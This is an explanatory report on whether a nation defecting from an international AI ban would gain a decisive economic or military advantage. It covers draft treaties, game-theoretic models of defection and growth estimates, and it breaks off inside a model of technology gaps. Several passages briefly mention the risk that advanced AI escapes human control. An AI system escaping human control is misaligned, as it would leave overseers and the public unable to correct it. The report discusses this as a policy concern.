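# Whether a Nation That Breaks an AI Ban Would Gain a Decisive Economic and Military Advantage

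## What an AI ban would forbid and what breaking it means

An AI ban is an international prohibition on building or using artificial intelligence above a stated limit. A moratorium is a ban that its parties intend to lift later. Supporters want a ban because they fear that very capable systems would escape human control. Critics usually reply that no such agreement could hold. Their objection depends on whether a state that kept advanced AI while all others gave it up would come to dominate them.

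Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in a 2024 essay that a nation that broke an AI ban would gain a decisive advantage. He called any arms control around superintelligence (AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly all mental work) "extremely unstable" (quoted in the 2026 forum post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*). He reasoned that a state a few months behind might never catch up, that every government would know this, and that "breakout", moving quickly from compliance to a decisive capability, would be too easy. Most critics of a moratorium argue along these lines, according to *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026). They grant that states might be better off if all of them halted, but think each one still has reason to carry on. Roussel and colleagues dispute this conclusion.

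In this report, a defector is a state that develops prohibited AI, and a complier is a state that keeps to the ban. How far a defector gets ahead depends on what the compliers have given up, which varies widely between proposed bans.

### Three scopes of ban

A broad ban would forbid nearly all machine learning, the methods by which computers learn patterns from data instead of following rules that programmers wrote. Countries that complied would keep general computing, including processors, databases, the internet, engineering simulations, and hand-written control software. They would lose chatbots, coding agents, and most modern translation and image recognition. The campaigns and drafts described below propose much narrower bans, but a broad ban is still useful to consider because it isolates what AI itself adds to a state's power.

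A capability freeze would hold AI at roughly its present level. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter calling for a simple version, a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to end in catastrophe, has proposed a much fuller version. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the complete text of a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty is meant to prevent superintelligence, but its restrictions are close to a freeze. It measures training in FLOP, the elementary arithmetic operations a computer performs to train a model. It would ban runs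 above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller runs unrestricted.

That limit is below the compute used to train the most advanced models when the draft was written. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and according to MIRI's *Summary* of the draft, about 30 models have been trained with more than 10²⁵. Those who comply could keep using existing models, including some they could no longer lawfully train. Narrow applications such as medical diagnosis, scientific discovery and industrial automation would also stay legal. Because better algorithms can produce more capable models with the same amount of compute, the draft also restricts research into general-purpose training methods and more efficient chips.

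A halt on superintelligence is narrower still. The best-known call for one is the Statement on Superintelligence, released by the Future of Life Institute on 22 October 2025, which had almost 65,000 signatures by the end of that month. The signatories ask for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. They include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the political strategist Steve Bannon and the former US national security adviser Susan Rice. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the announcement of the statement, defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks, and endorses controllable tools for health, energy and education.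 The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed the statement, denied that it was a ban "in the usual sense" and called it a demand for adequate safety measures. For a government deciding whether to comply, the prohibition would work as a moratorium with conditions for lifting it.

On that definition, compliers might lawfully keep AI just short of superintelligence, perhaps including artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most or all of the economically and militarily relevant mental work that humans do. Other texts with "superintelligence" in the title set a lower limit, so two treaties with the same name could leave compliers with very different AI. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of Sanders and Casar's bill in the US Congress, counts as superintelligence any system that can match human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks,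 which includes AGI. Scher and colleagues want capabilities to stop advancing before anyone builds an AGI that could automate AI research.

The defector's gain is the difference between what it can do with prohibited AI and what the compliers can do with legal tools. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) describe AI progress as a series of capability levels and doubt that any single level gives its holder control over everyone one level below. A state at level 30 might dominate rivals at level 15 but not rivals close behind it. If a broad ban leaves compliers with ordinary software at level 0, a freeze holds them at level 15, and a superintelligence halt lets them reach level 29, then a defector at level 30 is 30 levels ahead under the broad ban, 15 under the freeze and one under the halt.

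The numbers are made up, and the last one probably makes the narrow ban look better than it would be. If AI at level 29 can do much of the work of AI research, a defector would be close to level 30 from the start and might not stop there. The compliers would also be at 29, though, so they could resume development and follow quickly. Under a broad ban the gap would open much earlier, because even a defector with a hidden copy of a present-day model would have AI that no complier had.

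No ban of any of these three kinds is in force. By September 2026, there were bills against superintelligence in both the American and British legislatures (Perrigo 2026, *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*). The Sanders–Casar bill, which its sponsors unveiled on 23 September (Barrett 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*), combines two scopes. It would permanently prohibit superintelligence and pause other advanced AI until a new federal regulator is running. It would also commit the United States to seek agreements abroad. In Britain, more than 70 MPs and peers backed a similar bill, but the government declined to back it (Stan 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). At the United Nations that month, 22 countries adopted a declaration that AI must stay under human control, while President Trump rejected any international scheme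 to govern it (Aguirre 2026, *Statement*). Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their own draft does not yet exist.

### Three kinds of defector

A state can end up outside a ban in three ways, and the MIRI draft has provisions for each.

A secret cheat signs the ban and continues developing prohibited AI while claiming to comply. Secrecy gives it the advantage of surprise but limits it to the chips and staff it can hide. It also cannot openly sell the resulting system or spread it through its own economy without revealing the violation. This matters for claims about economic dominance, because a technology confined to one hidden facility directly adds little to national output.

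A country that withdraws openly leaves the treaty before building the AI it bans. The draft treaty would require twelve months' notice, and the other parties could use that year to make sure the country does not keep the capacity to pursue superintelligence. A government in a hurry might ignore the notice period. Whether or not it gives notice, it can then use its whole industry, but its rivals will know that the ban has broken down and can restart their own programmes.

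A country that never signed the ban has made no promise to break. The draft does not oblige members to enforce the prohibition on outsiders, but it permits them to act against one that tries to build superintelligence, with measures ranging from trade restrictions to targeted force as a last resort. How much an outsider gains depends heavily on where it starts. Scher and colleagues estimated in late 2025 that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up with the existing frontier in around six months. If the United States and China both paused without binding anyone else, they estimated that the next closest developer would need perhaps a couple of years to reach it. They add that nobody knows how much longer it would take to get from there to superintelligence. If a freeze lets complying countries keep their best models, a trailing outsider would spend that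 whole period catching up before it had any lead in AI.

### The incentive to defect as a game

The argument that a ban cannot hold can be stated as a game between two states, A and B. Each either complies or defects without knowing what the other will do. A payoff is a number for how much a state likes an outcome, all things considered. The numbers below come from a matrix that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use to present the view they then argue against, with "race" relabelled as "defect". A's payoff comes first in each cell.

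| | B complies | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A complies** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A defects** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

A state's best reply is the choice that gives it the most, given the other's choice. If B complies, A gets 3 by complying and 4 by defecting. If B defects, A gets 0 by complying and 2 by defecting. A's best reply is to defect in both cases, and the same holds for B. Both therefore defect and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both complied. W. W. Norton's *A Primer on Game Theory* explains that an outcome is stable when each side is playing its best reply to the other, because neither can do better by changing only its own choice. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium, and mutual defection is the only one here.

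This game is the prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) defines it by the order of four payoffs, T > R > P > S, where T is the temptation of defecting alone (4), R is the reward for mutual cooperation (3), P is the punishment for mutual defection (2) and S is the "sucker" payoff for cooperating alone (0). Only the order matters. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that an all-out race would bring severe risks, and they lower P from 2 to 1 to reflect them. The game is still a prisoner's dilemma because 1 is greater than 0, so convincing governments that a race would be very bad for everyone does not by itself give either one a reason to comply.

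Lowering the temptation does. Suppose that defecting alone is worth 2 instead of 4, and leave the other three payoffs as they were.

| | B complies | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A complies** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A defects** | 2, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B complies, A now gets 3 by complying and only 2 by defecting. If B defects, A still does better by defecting. There are therefore two Nash equilibria, mutual compliance and mutual defection, and both states prefer the first. This is an assurance game, also called a stag hunt, a trust game or a coordination game. The remaining reason for either state to defect is fear that the other will.

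That fear can be enough to make A defect. If A assigns probability *p* to B's compliance, complying is worth 3*p* to A on average, while defecting is worth 2 whatever B does. A should therefore comply only if it thinks the chance that B will comply is greater than two in three. A government that thought the odds were even would defect, although it would rather live under the ban. This threshold depends on the sizes of the payoffs as well as their order. A ban in an assurance game needs ways for each side to convince the other that it will comply. Such assurance does not help in a prisoner's dilemma, because a state gains most by cheating when the other complies.

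Several things could lower the defector's payoff from 4 to 2. The prohibited AI might add less than its builders hope, or rivals might soon catch up. The defector might lose control of its own system and suffer along with everyone else, or others might discover the project and punish the defector. Specialists disagree about which table fits. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a RAND study, models how two countries can get stuck racing when both would gain by stopping together. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that the contest over superintelligence is a trust dilemma, which is another name for the assurance game.

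### A head start and a decisive advantage

The temptation payoff also depends on what kind of lead the defector would have. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as a technological and general superiority large enough for its holder to achieve "complete world domination", a definition that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* entry points out that this standard is relative, since a technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough now. The standard also requires more than the power to destroy, because a state with a large nuclear arsenal can devastate its rivals and still be unable to rule them.

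Some writers think that such an advantage, once won, would be permanent. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes the argument that the first state with superintelligence could forcibly shut down every other AI programme, leaving nobody to catch up. The same paper says the winner might not be able to count on staying stable at home.

A first-mover advantage is much weaker: it is the extra benefit of having a technology before a rival does, and it may fade. Abraham and colleagues count influence over technical standards, access to new markets, diplomatic leverage and military benefits as examples. In their model, the country that comes second also receives a positive payoff, because it adopts the technology once the other has developed it, whereas a rival with a decisive strategic advantage could subjugate it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum write that without the prospect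 of domination, losing the race "loses much of its anticipated horror", since the others could resist the winner together and might catch up in time.

A decisive economic advantage falls between the two. It is a self-reinforcing lead, so the follower cannot catch up soon enough to matter to it. A state could have this advantage without being able to conquer any other state.

For a ban to be as unstable as Aschenbrenner expects, several conditions must hold. The prohibited AI must add a great deal to what complying states can lawfully keep, and the defector's lead must outlast their efforts to catch up. If the defector seeks domination, its lead must also overcome rivals that have nuclear weapons. Its government must expect to gain despite the risk of losing control of its own system, and to finish before other states detect the work and either stop it or restart their own. The temptation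 to defect must also persist when the same states face the choice year after year, with other states watching. Most of the formal research considers only a halt to AGI or superintelligence, with two states that resemble the United States and China. Analysis of a broad ban should start with how much AI gives a state beyond what ordinary computers provide.

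## How much more AI gives a state than ordinary computers do

Even under a broad AI ban, countries that comply still have ordinary computers, and their programmers can keep improving the software without AI. A country that breaks the ban therefore gains only what AI adds to ordinary computing.

States that comply with an AI ban would keep ordinary software, which is worth a great deal. US labour productivity, or output per hour worked, grew by about 2 percent a year between 2017 and 2024, and *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation* (Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues, 2026) attributes half of that growth to software products and software research. Some of this software used machine learning, and a broad ban would take it away. But chatbots and coding agents came into wide use only in the last two years of the period, so most of the gain probably came from software that complying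 states could keep.

### What ordinary computers did for growth

Computers took decades to make a visible difference to national output. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that one could see the computer age everywhere except in the productivity statistics, a puzzle that became known as the Solow paradox.

Growth accounting, a method Solow pioneered, explains much of it. It splits the growth of output among the inputs that produced it. Each input contributes its share of national income multiplied by its own growth rate, so an input that earns 1 percent of income and grows by 25 percent a year adds only a quarter of a percentage point to growth. The rest is growth in total factor productivity (TFP), which reflects better technology and organisation.

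Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel, two Federal Reserve economists, applied this method in 1994 and concluded that the apparent puzzle came from unrealistic expectations. Computers were still a small part of businesses' equipment and buildings, so even very fast growth in computing power could not raise the total much. In *The Resurgence of Growth in the Late 1990s* (2000), Oliner and Sichel updated the figures and estimated that from 1974 to 1990 computer hardware added about a quarter of a percentage point a year to US growth, and software and communication equipment about a tenth of a point each.

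The contribution of computers to growth then rose sharply in the late 1990s. US labour productivity grew by about 1.5 percent a year in the first half of the decade and 2.6 percent in the second half. Greater use of information technology accounted for 0.45 percentage points of the increase, and faster progress in making computers and chips accounted for another 0.26, together about two-thirds of it. Dale Jorgenson and Kevin Stiroh also found a large rise in the contribution of computers. *Information Technology and the U.S. Productivity Revival*, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York paper, describes an emerging consensus that both making and using the technology had driven the revival.

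The surge lasted less than ten years. In figures Sichel later presented, US labour productivity grew by 1.6 percent a year from 1974 to 1995, 3.2 percent from 1995 to 2004, and 1.7 percent from 2004 to 2012. *Is the Information Technology Revolution Over?* (Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, 2013) found that information technology still contributed significantly to growth after 2004, but less than in the preceding years. In its best period, then, general computing helped to raise annual productivity growth by about 1.5 percentage points.

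Part of the delay came from the work of putting computers to use. *Understanding AI and Productivity* (Syverson, 2026) explains that firms have to train workers, reorganise departments and design new processes before a general-purpose technology pays off. National accounts record what this work costs but mostly do not count its results as investment. Measured productivity therefore understates true productivity at first and overstates it later, a pattern economists call the productivity J-curve. Syverson, Erik Brynjolfsson and Daniel Rock found that the understatement could last well over a decade for earlier technologies.

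AI may well follow the same order. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) describes the usual sequence as better and cheaper technology first, then adoption by firms, then measurable gains in productivity. If so, a defector would pay for its AI early and get most of the economic benefit years later. A defector that had to keep its system secret might never get that benefit.

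### Estimates of what AI adds

Published estimates of AI's effect on economic growth range from an increase of less than a tenth of a percentage point a year to growth without limit. The estimates differ mainly in how much work AI is assumed to take over.

Daron Acemoglu of MIT produced the best-known low estimate in 2024. As International Center for Law & Economics' *AI, Productivity, and Labor Markets* (2026) explains, he used Hulten's theorem to limit the total gain by the share of GDP that goes to tasks AI can perform. If AI made tasks worth 5 percent of GDP cheaper by 13 percent, for example, productivity across the economy would rise by 0.05 × 0.13, or about 0.65 percent. According to *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026), Acemoglu put the rise in total factor productivity at no more than 0.66 percent over ten years, and below 0.53 percent after allowing for tasks that are hard for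 AI to learn because they depend on context and have no objective measure of success.

Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of Acemoglu's empirical choices later that year. Jones and Tonetti (2026) report in *Past Automation and Future A.I* that the pair calculated a gain of 0.7 points a year, compared with his figure of less than 0.1. Acemoglu's method suits a single generation of AI, whose tasks can be listed and priced. It is less suited to a technology that keeps taking on new tasks, so his estimate is more informative about the AI a freeze would preserve than about the AI a defector would build.

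*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) allows the range of tasks to grow. It is a working paper from the Anthropic Institute, which belongs to the AI company Anthropic. It compares three possible US economies in 2030 with one that has no AI and grows by 2 percent a year, and it attaches no probabilities to the scenarios.

| Scenario for 2030 | Share of work AI can affect | Share of that work on which people use it | Log gain per task | GDP above the no-AI path | GDP growth that year |
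|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 20% | 20% | 0.30 | 1.6% | 2.4% |
| Substantial | 30% | 40% | 0.45 | 8.3% | 5.4% |
| Extreme | 50% | 60% | 0.80 | 32.4% | 15.4% |

A log gain of 0.30 means that a task yields about 35 percent more for the same effort. A gain of 0.45 means 57 percent more, and 0.80 means a little over 120 percent more. Multiplying the three inputs by one another and by labour's 60 percent share of income comes close to the model's TFP results. In the modest case, 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.30 × 0.6 gives 0.7 percent. In the extreme case, the same calculation gives about 14 percent, compared with 13.4 percent in the full model. GDP rises by more than TFP because higher productivity attracts investment.

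Under a broad ban, a state chooses roughly between having AI and having none. In these scenarios, a state that openly broke the ban would be 2 to 32 percent richer by 2030 than if it had complied.

A freeze would leave the compliers much better off. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI could affect about 14 percent of work, and that people were using it on about a tenth of that. If compliers froze AI at that level but went on to use it for the whole 14 percent, with log gains of 0.30 to 0.45 per task, the same multiplication gives a TFP rise of roughly 2.5 to 4 percent, about as much as in the substantial scenario. *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (冯, 2026) reports that the economist Jason Furman, a former White House adviser, made a similar point in an interview with the Chinese outlet Yicai. He said that even if the models never improved again, people were using only a small part of what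 the models could already do. A state that defected from a freeze would gain only what newer systems add.

Estimates are much larger in models where production no longer needs people. A country can normally build machines faster than it can add workers, so each extra machine has fewer people to run it and adds less output. If AI and robots can do every task, the machines supply the labour too, and output is proportional to the stock of machines. Output is then B × K, where K is the capital stock and B is the annual output per unit of capital. If a country invests 20 percent of output and 5 percent of its capital wears out each year, capital grows at a rate of 0.2B − 0.05. With B at 0.4, roughly today's ratio of output to capital, capital grows 3 percent a year. If better machines raised B to 1.6, it would grow 27 percent a year.

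AI could also raise B by doing research. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes a sequence in which AI first speeds up work on AI, the improved systems then design better robots, and the robots eventually build factories and more robots. People would have to help build the first general-purpose robots, so this expansion would start gradually. No economy has grown like this. Past general-purpose technologies raised annual productivity growth by 1 to 1.5 percentage points for a decade or two, according to Syverson. Nobody has observed the increase of 5 to 10 percentage points a year that some AI enthusiasts expect.

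Research may also depend on tasks that only people can do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) derives a ceiling on research capacity when computing power is unlimited:

R = L × (1 − α)^(−1/(1 − σ))

Here L is the human research workforce, α is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. With σ at 0.5, the most that automation can multiply research capacity by is 4 when half of the tasks are automated, 100 at 90 percent, and 10,000 at 99 percent. Most of the increase therefore comes when AI can do nearly all of the tasks. The paper also finds that sustaining an acceleration requires AI to become cheaper to run as well as better, because efficiency gains increase the number of automated researchers much as population growth increases a human workforce.

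These models concern AI that replaces nearly all labour, so they apply to bans that keep complying countries from having AGI. They give much less reason to fear defection from a ban that covers only superintelligence. If the ban lets complying countries use AGI and robots that can do every job, their growth can accelerate sharply too.

### The weak-link argument

Charles Jones, a Stanford economist, is a leading advocate of the view that unautomated tasks will hold growth back for a long time. In an essay discussed in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), he points out that a modern desktop machine has roughly 100 million times the computing power of the best computers of the early 1970s. US growth still stayed near 2 percent a year. Jones adds in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that information technology still earns less than 5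 percent of the value the US economy produces. As computing became abundant, its price fell, and scarce inputs kept most of the income.

Jones calls the scarce inputs weak links. An example is the O-ring, a rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986 even though the shuttle's other parts were highly advanced. Production has weak links when σ is below 1, which means that every task is essential and unlimited output of some tasks cannot make up for a shortage of others.

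Jones and Tonetti work out what would happen if machines became infinitely productive at one group of tasks while the output of all other tasks stayed the same. If the first group accounts for a share s of GDP, total output rises by a factor of

(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Software makes up about 2 percent of US GDP. If the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.5, infinitely productive software would raise GDP by about 2 percent. In Jones and Tonetti's preferred case, where σ is 0.3, AI that became infinitely good at cognitive work worth a third of GDP would raise GDP by only 18 percent.

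That result depends heavily on σ. The same automation of cognitive work would multiply GDP by 1.5 if σ were 0.5 and by 3.4 if σ were 0.75. Korinek and colleagues note that estimates of σ range from below 1 to above 1. If σ is 1 or higher, tasks are no longer essential and the argument fails.

The calculation also assumes that displaced workers stay idle. In practice, many would move to jobs that AI could not do, which would raise output in the tasks that limit total output. If all the resources freed by automation were just as useful in those remaining tasks, output there would grow by half, and the overall gain at σ = 0.3 would be nearly 80 percent instead of 18. The actual gain would be less than 80 percent, especially in the first few years, because retraining an accountant as an electrician takes time.

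Over longer periods, the weak links can disappear. Jones and Tonetti simulate this in a model where automation produces new ideas and new ideas permit more automation. If AI continues the pattern of US business since 1950, growth rises slowly to 2.5 percent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is only 13 percent above its old trend. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income in the model then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

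Another of their exercises resembles a ban more closely. They estimate what would have happened if the United States had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but kept improving the machines it already used. TFP growth would have fallen by 87 percent, from 1.2 percent a year to about 0.2, and by 2023 productivity would have been less than half its actual level. Most growth came from giving machines more kinds of work, so a country that forbids this eventually becomes much less productive than it would have been.

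The estimate is fragile, though. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's research tool which tasks became automated and when, a measurement they call "heroic". If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, the gap they found between the progress of machines and of workers nearly disappears. An AI ban would also be less severe than their hypothetical freeze, because engineers could still automate new tasks with ordinary software and machinery. The losses also build up slowly, which limits the harm from a moratorium of a few years more than the harm from a permanent ban.

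Coey (2026) argues in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that economists and AI researchers expect such different things mainly because they disagree about weak links. A survey of forecasters supports this. Experts surveyed in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) disagreed mainly about what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less about how quickly it would arrive. Some theorists think these bottlenecks can be overcome in time. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model in which growth explodes despite them, provided automation spreads fast enough.

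GDP may also be the wrong measure for a government that fears a rival. Childcare and nursing can hold down GDP growth without holding down drone production. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* forecasts physical output (factories, infrastructure and manufactured goods) and treats GDP separately. Military production has weak links of its own, such as minerals, energy and testing, but a state could prioritize those over the rest of the economy when assigning its AI and workers.

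Weak links also help attackers, because production needs every link to hold, while an attacker may need to break only one to do damage. Jones's example is an AI that is superhuman at software engineering, which a malicious user could turn against the financial system or a virology laboratory. A defector might therefore be able to do much more damage before its economy had grown much.

### What the statistics showed by late 2026

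By the end of 2026 the AI boom had clearly affected spending and had perhaps begun to affect productivity. Spending on data centres and the equipment inside them was about 2.5 percent of US GDP, or some $840 billion a year, according to Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*. Using the Federal Reserve's large model of the economy, Furman estimated that this spending had raised GDP by only about 0.3 percent by the third quarter of 2026, because the United States imported most of the equipment. Including the effect of the rise in share prices that came with the boom increased the estimate to about 0.6 percent.

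Both numbers measure extra demand and exclude what AI helps people produce. A state would get much the same demand from building railways. Furman also sees some signs of higher productivity, but calls them "debatable and not large". In the Yicai interview, Furman estimated that AI had added about half a point in total since 2019. Furman expected US productivity growth to rise from 1.5 to around 2.5 percent a year, far below the 10 percent that some in Silicon Valley hope for.

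US labour productivity has grown about 2.2 percent a year since mid-2022, compared with 1.5 percent in the 2010s. Syverson doubts that AI started this pickup, since spending on AI was still small then, but thinks it may be contributing by now. Productivity growth has tended to speed up more in industries that use more AI, although the relationship is too weak to rule out chance. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), also concludes that AI's effect on national productivity has been small so far and that the pickup probably has older causes. It still predicts large and lasting effects, partly because AI is already speeding up research.

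Other measures show less of a boom. Labour productivity can rise without better technology when businesses work their existing staff and equipment harder. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* cites a total factor productivity (TFP) series that removes this effect. TFP in that series grew by 0.07 percent in the year to early 2026, while labour productivity grew by about 2.5 percent. In February, *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reported a more optimistic reading, that the economy has passed the bottom of the J-curve and started to see gains.

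The statistics mostly cover the first years of chatbots and coding tools, so they show that a broad ban would have cost its members little by 2026. They are a poor guide to AGI, because a technology that does 5 percent of a job may barely show up in national accounts even if its successor could do the whole job.

### How a growth edge compounds

A small difference in growth can produce a large difference in output if it lasts. If a defector's economy grows faster than a complier's by a rate g each year for T years, the ratio of the defector's output to the complier's is multiplied by e^(gT), where e is about 2.718. A growth advantage of half a percentage point for ten years multiplies the ratio by e^(0.005 × 10), or about 1.05.

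| Defector's growth edge, points a year | Relative output after ten years | Estimate with an edge of about this size |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | up 1% | Acemoglu's ceiling |
| 0.5 | up 5% | US information technology, 1974–1990 |
| 0.7 | up 7% | Aghion and Bunel |
| 1 | up 11% | Furman's forecast |
| 3 | up 35% | Slightly below the substantial scenario in 2030 |
| 13.4 | 3.8 times | The extreme scenario in 2030, if it continued |
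| 20 | 7.4 times | Models in which machines replace all labour |

The effect of faster growth depends on the relative size of the two economies at the start. If the defector's economy is half the size of the complier's, it would take about 139 years to catch up by growing half a percentage point a year faster, 23 years by growing 3 points faster, and three and a half years by growing 20 points faster. A small country with moderately useful AI would not overtake the United States or China within any period that their governments plan for.

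The formula also assumes that the edge stays constant. A single improvement raises output once and then stops adding to growth. The 18 percent gain from automating cognitive work, spread over a decade, would add about 1.7 percentage points to annual growth during that decade and nothing afterwards. An edge could also grow, if being ahead helps a state get further ahead. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026) models this possibility, assuming that AGI can fully replace human labour.

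Under a broad ban, the defector's edge includes everything AI contributes. With AI like that of 2026, most estimates of this edge are one percentage point a year or less, which is worth having but would not transform the balance between large states in ten years. The edge reaches 3 points or more only if the defector builds and deploys much better systems.

Under a freeze, the defector starts with a smaller edge because the compliers can keep putting existing AI to use for years. In the scenarios for 2030, an economy on the extreme path is 32 percent larger than one without AI, but only 22 percent larger than one on the substantial path. The risk for compliers comes later, if the defector reaches AGI and removes from its own economy the weak links that still limit theirs.

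There is almost no historical data for estimating what a state would gain by breaking a halt on superintelligence. If the complying states already have AI that does most mental work, the weak-link formula suggests that doing the same work better would add little. The economic advantage of superintelligence would have to come from much faster research or from automating physical jobs that lawful AI could not do. Estimates of that advantage rest on theory, and it could be very large or quite small.

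### The Soviet lag in computing

The Cold War is a partial test of what happens to a great power whose main rival has much better computers. In the late 1960s the Soviet government decided to base its main line of computers on IBM's System/360, announced in 1964. The first of these Soviet-bloc machines came out in the early 1970s, after IBM had introduced its next generation, so Soviet industry was seven or eight years behind in mainframes. It fell further behind in personal computers and never made nearly as many as the United States did.

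Copying IBM's computers gave Soviet users access to a large stock of Western software, but work on each copy could not begin until IBM had finished the design. The United States and its allies widened the gap by restricting exports of advanced computers and electronics to the Soviet bloc. Central planning also held Soviet computing back. *How the Battle for Control Could Crush AI's Promise* (Frey, 2025) contrasts Zelenograd, the centrally controlled Soviet electronics city, with Silicon Valley, where many firms could try different ideas. Frey argues that planners could manage standardised production but did badly when nobody knew which technology would succeed.

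The direct economic loss from the lag was probably modest. Oliner and Sichel's figures imply that information technology added slightly less than half a percentage point a year to American growth from 1974 to 1990. If the Soviet economy had gained none of this, it would have lost about 7 or 8 percent of its output relative to the United States over the whole period. This estimate is rough because it applies American figures to a planned economy and leaves out quality improvements that the statistics missed. The great surge in American growth began in 1995, four years after the Soviet Union dissolved, so a shortage of computers can explain only a small part of Soviet economic decline.

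Soviet commanders worried more about the military effect. In 1984 Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, then chief of the general staff, warned that new precision-guided conventional weapons, which relied on advanced electronics, were becoming nearly as effective as weapons of mass destruction. American forces used such weapons with great success in 1991 against an Iraqi army with largely Soviet equipment. But Iraq was far weaker than the Soviet Union, and Soviet and NATO forces never fought the war that would have shown how much the lag mattered. The Soviet Union kept a very large army and a nuclear arsenal throughout.

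The Soviet Union had computers several years out of date and was trying hard to get better ones, so its experience is better evidence about a freeze than about a broad ban. The effect of the lag is also hard to separate from the effect of the Soviet economic system. Frey points out that southern Europe stagnated during the computer revolution and that Japan stalled when innovation shifted to software, although both could buy American machines. A state can have the technology and still fail to benefit from it, whether it breaks the ban or complies with it.

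Computers of the 1970s helped engineers design better computers, but people still did most of the research, so the American lead grew only as fast as human engineers could work. The largest difference with AI is that a system able to do the engineers' work would remove that limit.

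## Whether an early lead lasts

Technological leads usually shrink. Followers copy what worked, avoid the leader's mistakes and buy equipment that the leader had to invent. A lead in AI could last longer if the AI helps build its successor or earns enough to pay for computing power that no follower can match. Sytsma, an economist at RAND, built a model to find out when a lead fades and when it compounds into a decisive economic advantage.

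The model describes a race between a leading bloc and a following bloc, both free to develop AGI. Under a ban, one of them would have stopped, which changes several of the model's terms.

### Three gaps and three equations

The technology gap, x, is how much better the leader's AI and other technology are than the follower's. The deployment gap, z, is how much more work AI does in the leader's economy. The hardware gap, h, is the leader's advantage in the chips, data centres and electricity needed to run AI. Each gap is the natural logarithm of a ratio, so 0 means that the two are equal and 0.5 means that the leader has about 1.65 times as much as the follower.

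Three equations give the change in each gap per year:

dx/dt = φ + λx·x + β·z

dz/dt = ξ + ρ·x + λz·z − τ·max(z − h, 0)

dh/dt = ψ + μ·y + λh·h

The terms φ, ξ and ψ represent the leader's head start. They widen the gaps for a few months or years and then fade, after which only feedback affects the gaps.

Each λ is the rate at which a gap grows or shrinks by itself. A negative λ means that the gap closes, because the follower imitates the leader's technology, adopts it more widely or builds its own data centres. With a λ of −0.14, a gap halves in about five years. A positive λx means that better AI speeds up further AI research, so the technology gap widens. Sytsma calls this an intelligence explosion.

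The remaining parameters measure how strongly the gaps affect one another. β measures how much developers learn from running AI at scale, ρ measures how strongly better AI attracts more users, and μ measures how much more a richer bloc can spend on hardware. The last term in the second equation represents the hardware bottleneck, which pulls deployment back with strength τ when the deployment gap exceeds the hardware gap.

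The income gap, y, depends on the gaps in technology (x), deployment (z) and ordinary capital such as buildings and machines (k). Capital earns 30 percent of income in the model, so y = 0.3k + 0.7(x + z). If investment responds quickly, k and y both soon equal x + z. A leader with technology and deployment gaps of 0.2 each would then be about 49 percent richer than the follower. If investment responds slowly, the same leader would start about 32 percent richer and take years to reach 49 percent.

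### When a lead fades

Suppose first that both blocs have all the hardware they want. A technology gap leads to a deployment gap, and the deployment gap then adds to the technology gap. The lead fades only if imitation removes more than this loop adds. In the model that requires two conditions:

λx + λz < 0 and λx·λz > β·ρ

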